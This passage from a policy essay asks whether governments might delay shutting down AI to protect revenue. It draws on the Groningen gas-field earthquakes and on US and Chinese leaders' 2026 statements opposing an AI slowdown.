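The Netherlands provides better evidence that revenue can delay a safety decision. Extracting gas from the Groningen field, the largest in Europe, caused earthquakes. After a strong one in August 2012, the mining regulator advised the government in January 2013 to cut production as far and as fast as was realistic. The minister ordered more research instead, and production rose that year. The state earned around €15 billion from natural gas in 2013, about 5% of its revenue.

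A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that governments had for years put gas income and a secure supply ahead of the safety of people in Groningen. The Netherlands was a rich democracy with low debt, and it depended on gas about as much as California depends on AI. This suggests that governments outside true rentier states might also hesitate to shut down a source of income.

In 2018, after another earthquake, the Dutch government decided to phase out production at the field. By then the state's gas income had fallen to well under a third of its 2013 level, so the decision cost much less than it would have five years earlier. But when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove gas prices to record highs in 2022, the government kept production near the minimum and gave up a very large windfall. It stopped regular production in October 2023, almost eleven years after the regulator's advice.

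The earthquakes damaged thousands of homes but killed no one directly, so officials had less reason to hurry than if they had feared a catastrophe. However, residents could see the cracks in their walls, while an AI catastrophe might give no such warning.

### What governments said about slowing AI in 2026

Leaders of several AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns. Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium and warned that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI.

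On 14 September a spokesman for China's foreign ministry also dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Many people in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt by the United States to keep its lead.

When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he asked both countries to keep AI under human control. Trump had already written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (L.A. Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). The two governments agreed on a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not slow AI down.

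On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* quoted him on why he had not wanted to cooperate much with China: "Because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He added that working with Xi on AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

The administration's tone softened a little after the midterm elections. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨美白宮顧問:即使數據中心建設放緩 經濟仍能蓬勃發展*, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 6 November that the economy could thrive even if data centre construction slowed, and that not every planned centre had to be built. A government that feared for its revenue would be more likely to emphasise the cost of slowing down. But Hassett had reason to reassure investors just after the sell-off, and he was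 talking about new data centres, while existing systems would keep running.

On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal safeguards but had not defined "minimal", according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Ten days later Hassett again stressed the need to keep America's lead, arguing in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that the country's systems could become vulnerable without it.

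None of these officials gave lost tax revenue as a reason for refusing to slow AI. The closest reason they gave was economic growth. Trump, for example, said "We don't want to stifle growth", according to Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan*. Officials were aware of the wider economic risk. A leaked Treasury Department report warned that AI companies had become deeply entrenched in the economy, according to Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026), which summarised another outlet's reporting.

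Trump said AI companies would give more money to schools near data centres to reduce opposition. Towns that accept this money will have more to lose if the data centres close.

The statements don't mention federal revenue, but that is weak evidence against the argument that a government might refuse to shut AI down to protect its revenue. Few politicians would admit to keeping a dangerous technology for the tax revenue, and AI still supplies too little of it to influence such a decision much. The statements do show that a government can refuse to slow AI before its budget depends on AI revenue.

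### Reasons that have nothing to do with revenue

Rivalry with China was the most common reason American officials gave. If the United States shut down its systems alone, it would lose its lead and still face the danger from Chinese ones. In the leader's calculation, a shutdown that removes only half of the danger raises the threshold for shutting down from 50% to about 67%. A larger buffer would not reduce the remaining danger, but an agreement that both countries could verify might.

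A government might also refuse because its leader doesn't believe the warnings about AI. Trump called them "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A leader who thinks there is no danger has no reason to order a shutdown, even if it costs nothing. Probably only better evidence of the danger or a serious incident would change such a leader's mind.

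Lobbying is harder to separate from fear of losing revenue, because companies and finance ministries both lose money when AI systems stop, and a company can remind ministers how much tax it pays. The companies disagreed in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman wanted to slow down and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, suspected Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals.

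One way to test whether a government is refusing to shut AI down because it fears losing revenue would be to offer it a guaranteed replacement, such as a loan from its allies. If its leaders still refused, they must have had another reason. Another test would be to compare governments that depend on AI revenue to different degrees. California depends on it much more than the federal government does, yet in September 2025 it passed a law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But that law costs the state almost no revenue, so it is weak evidence of what California would do if a safety measure threatened a tenth of its budget.
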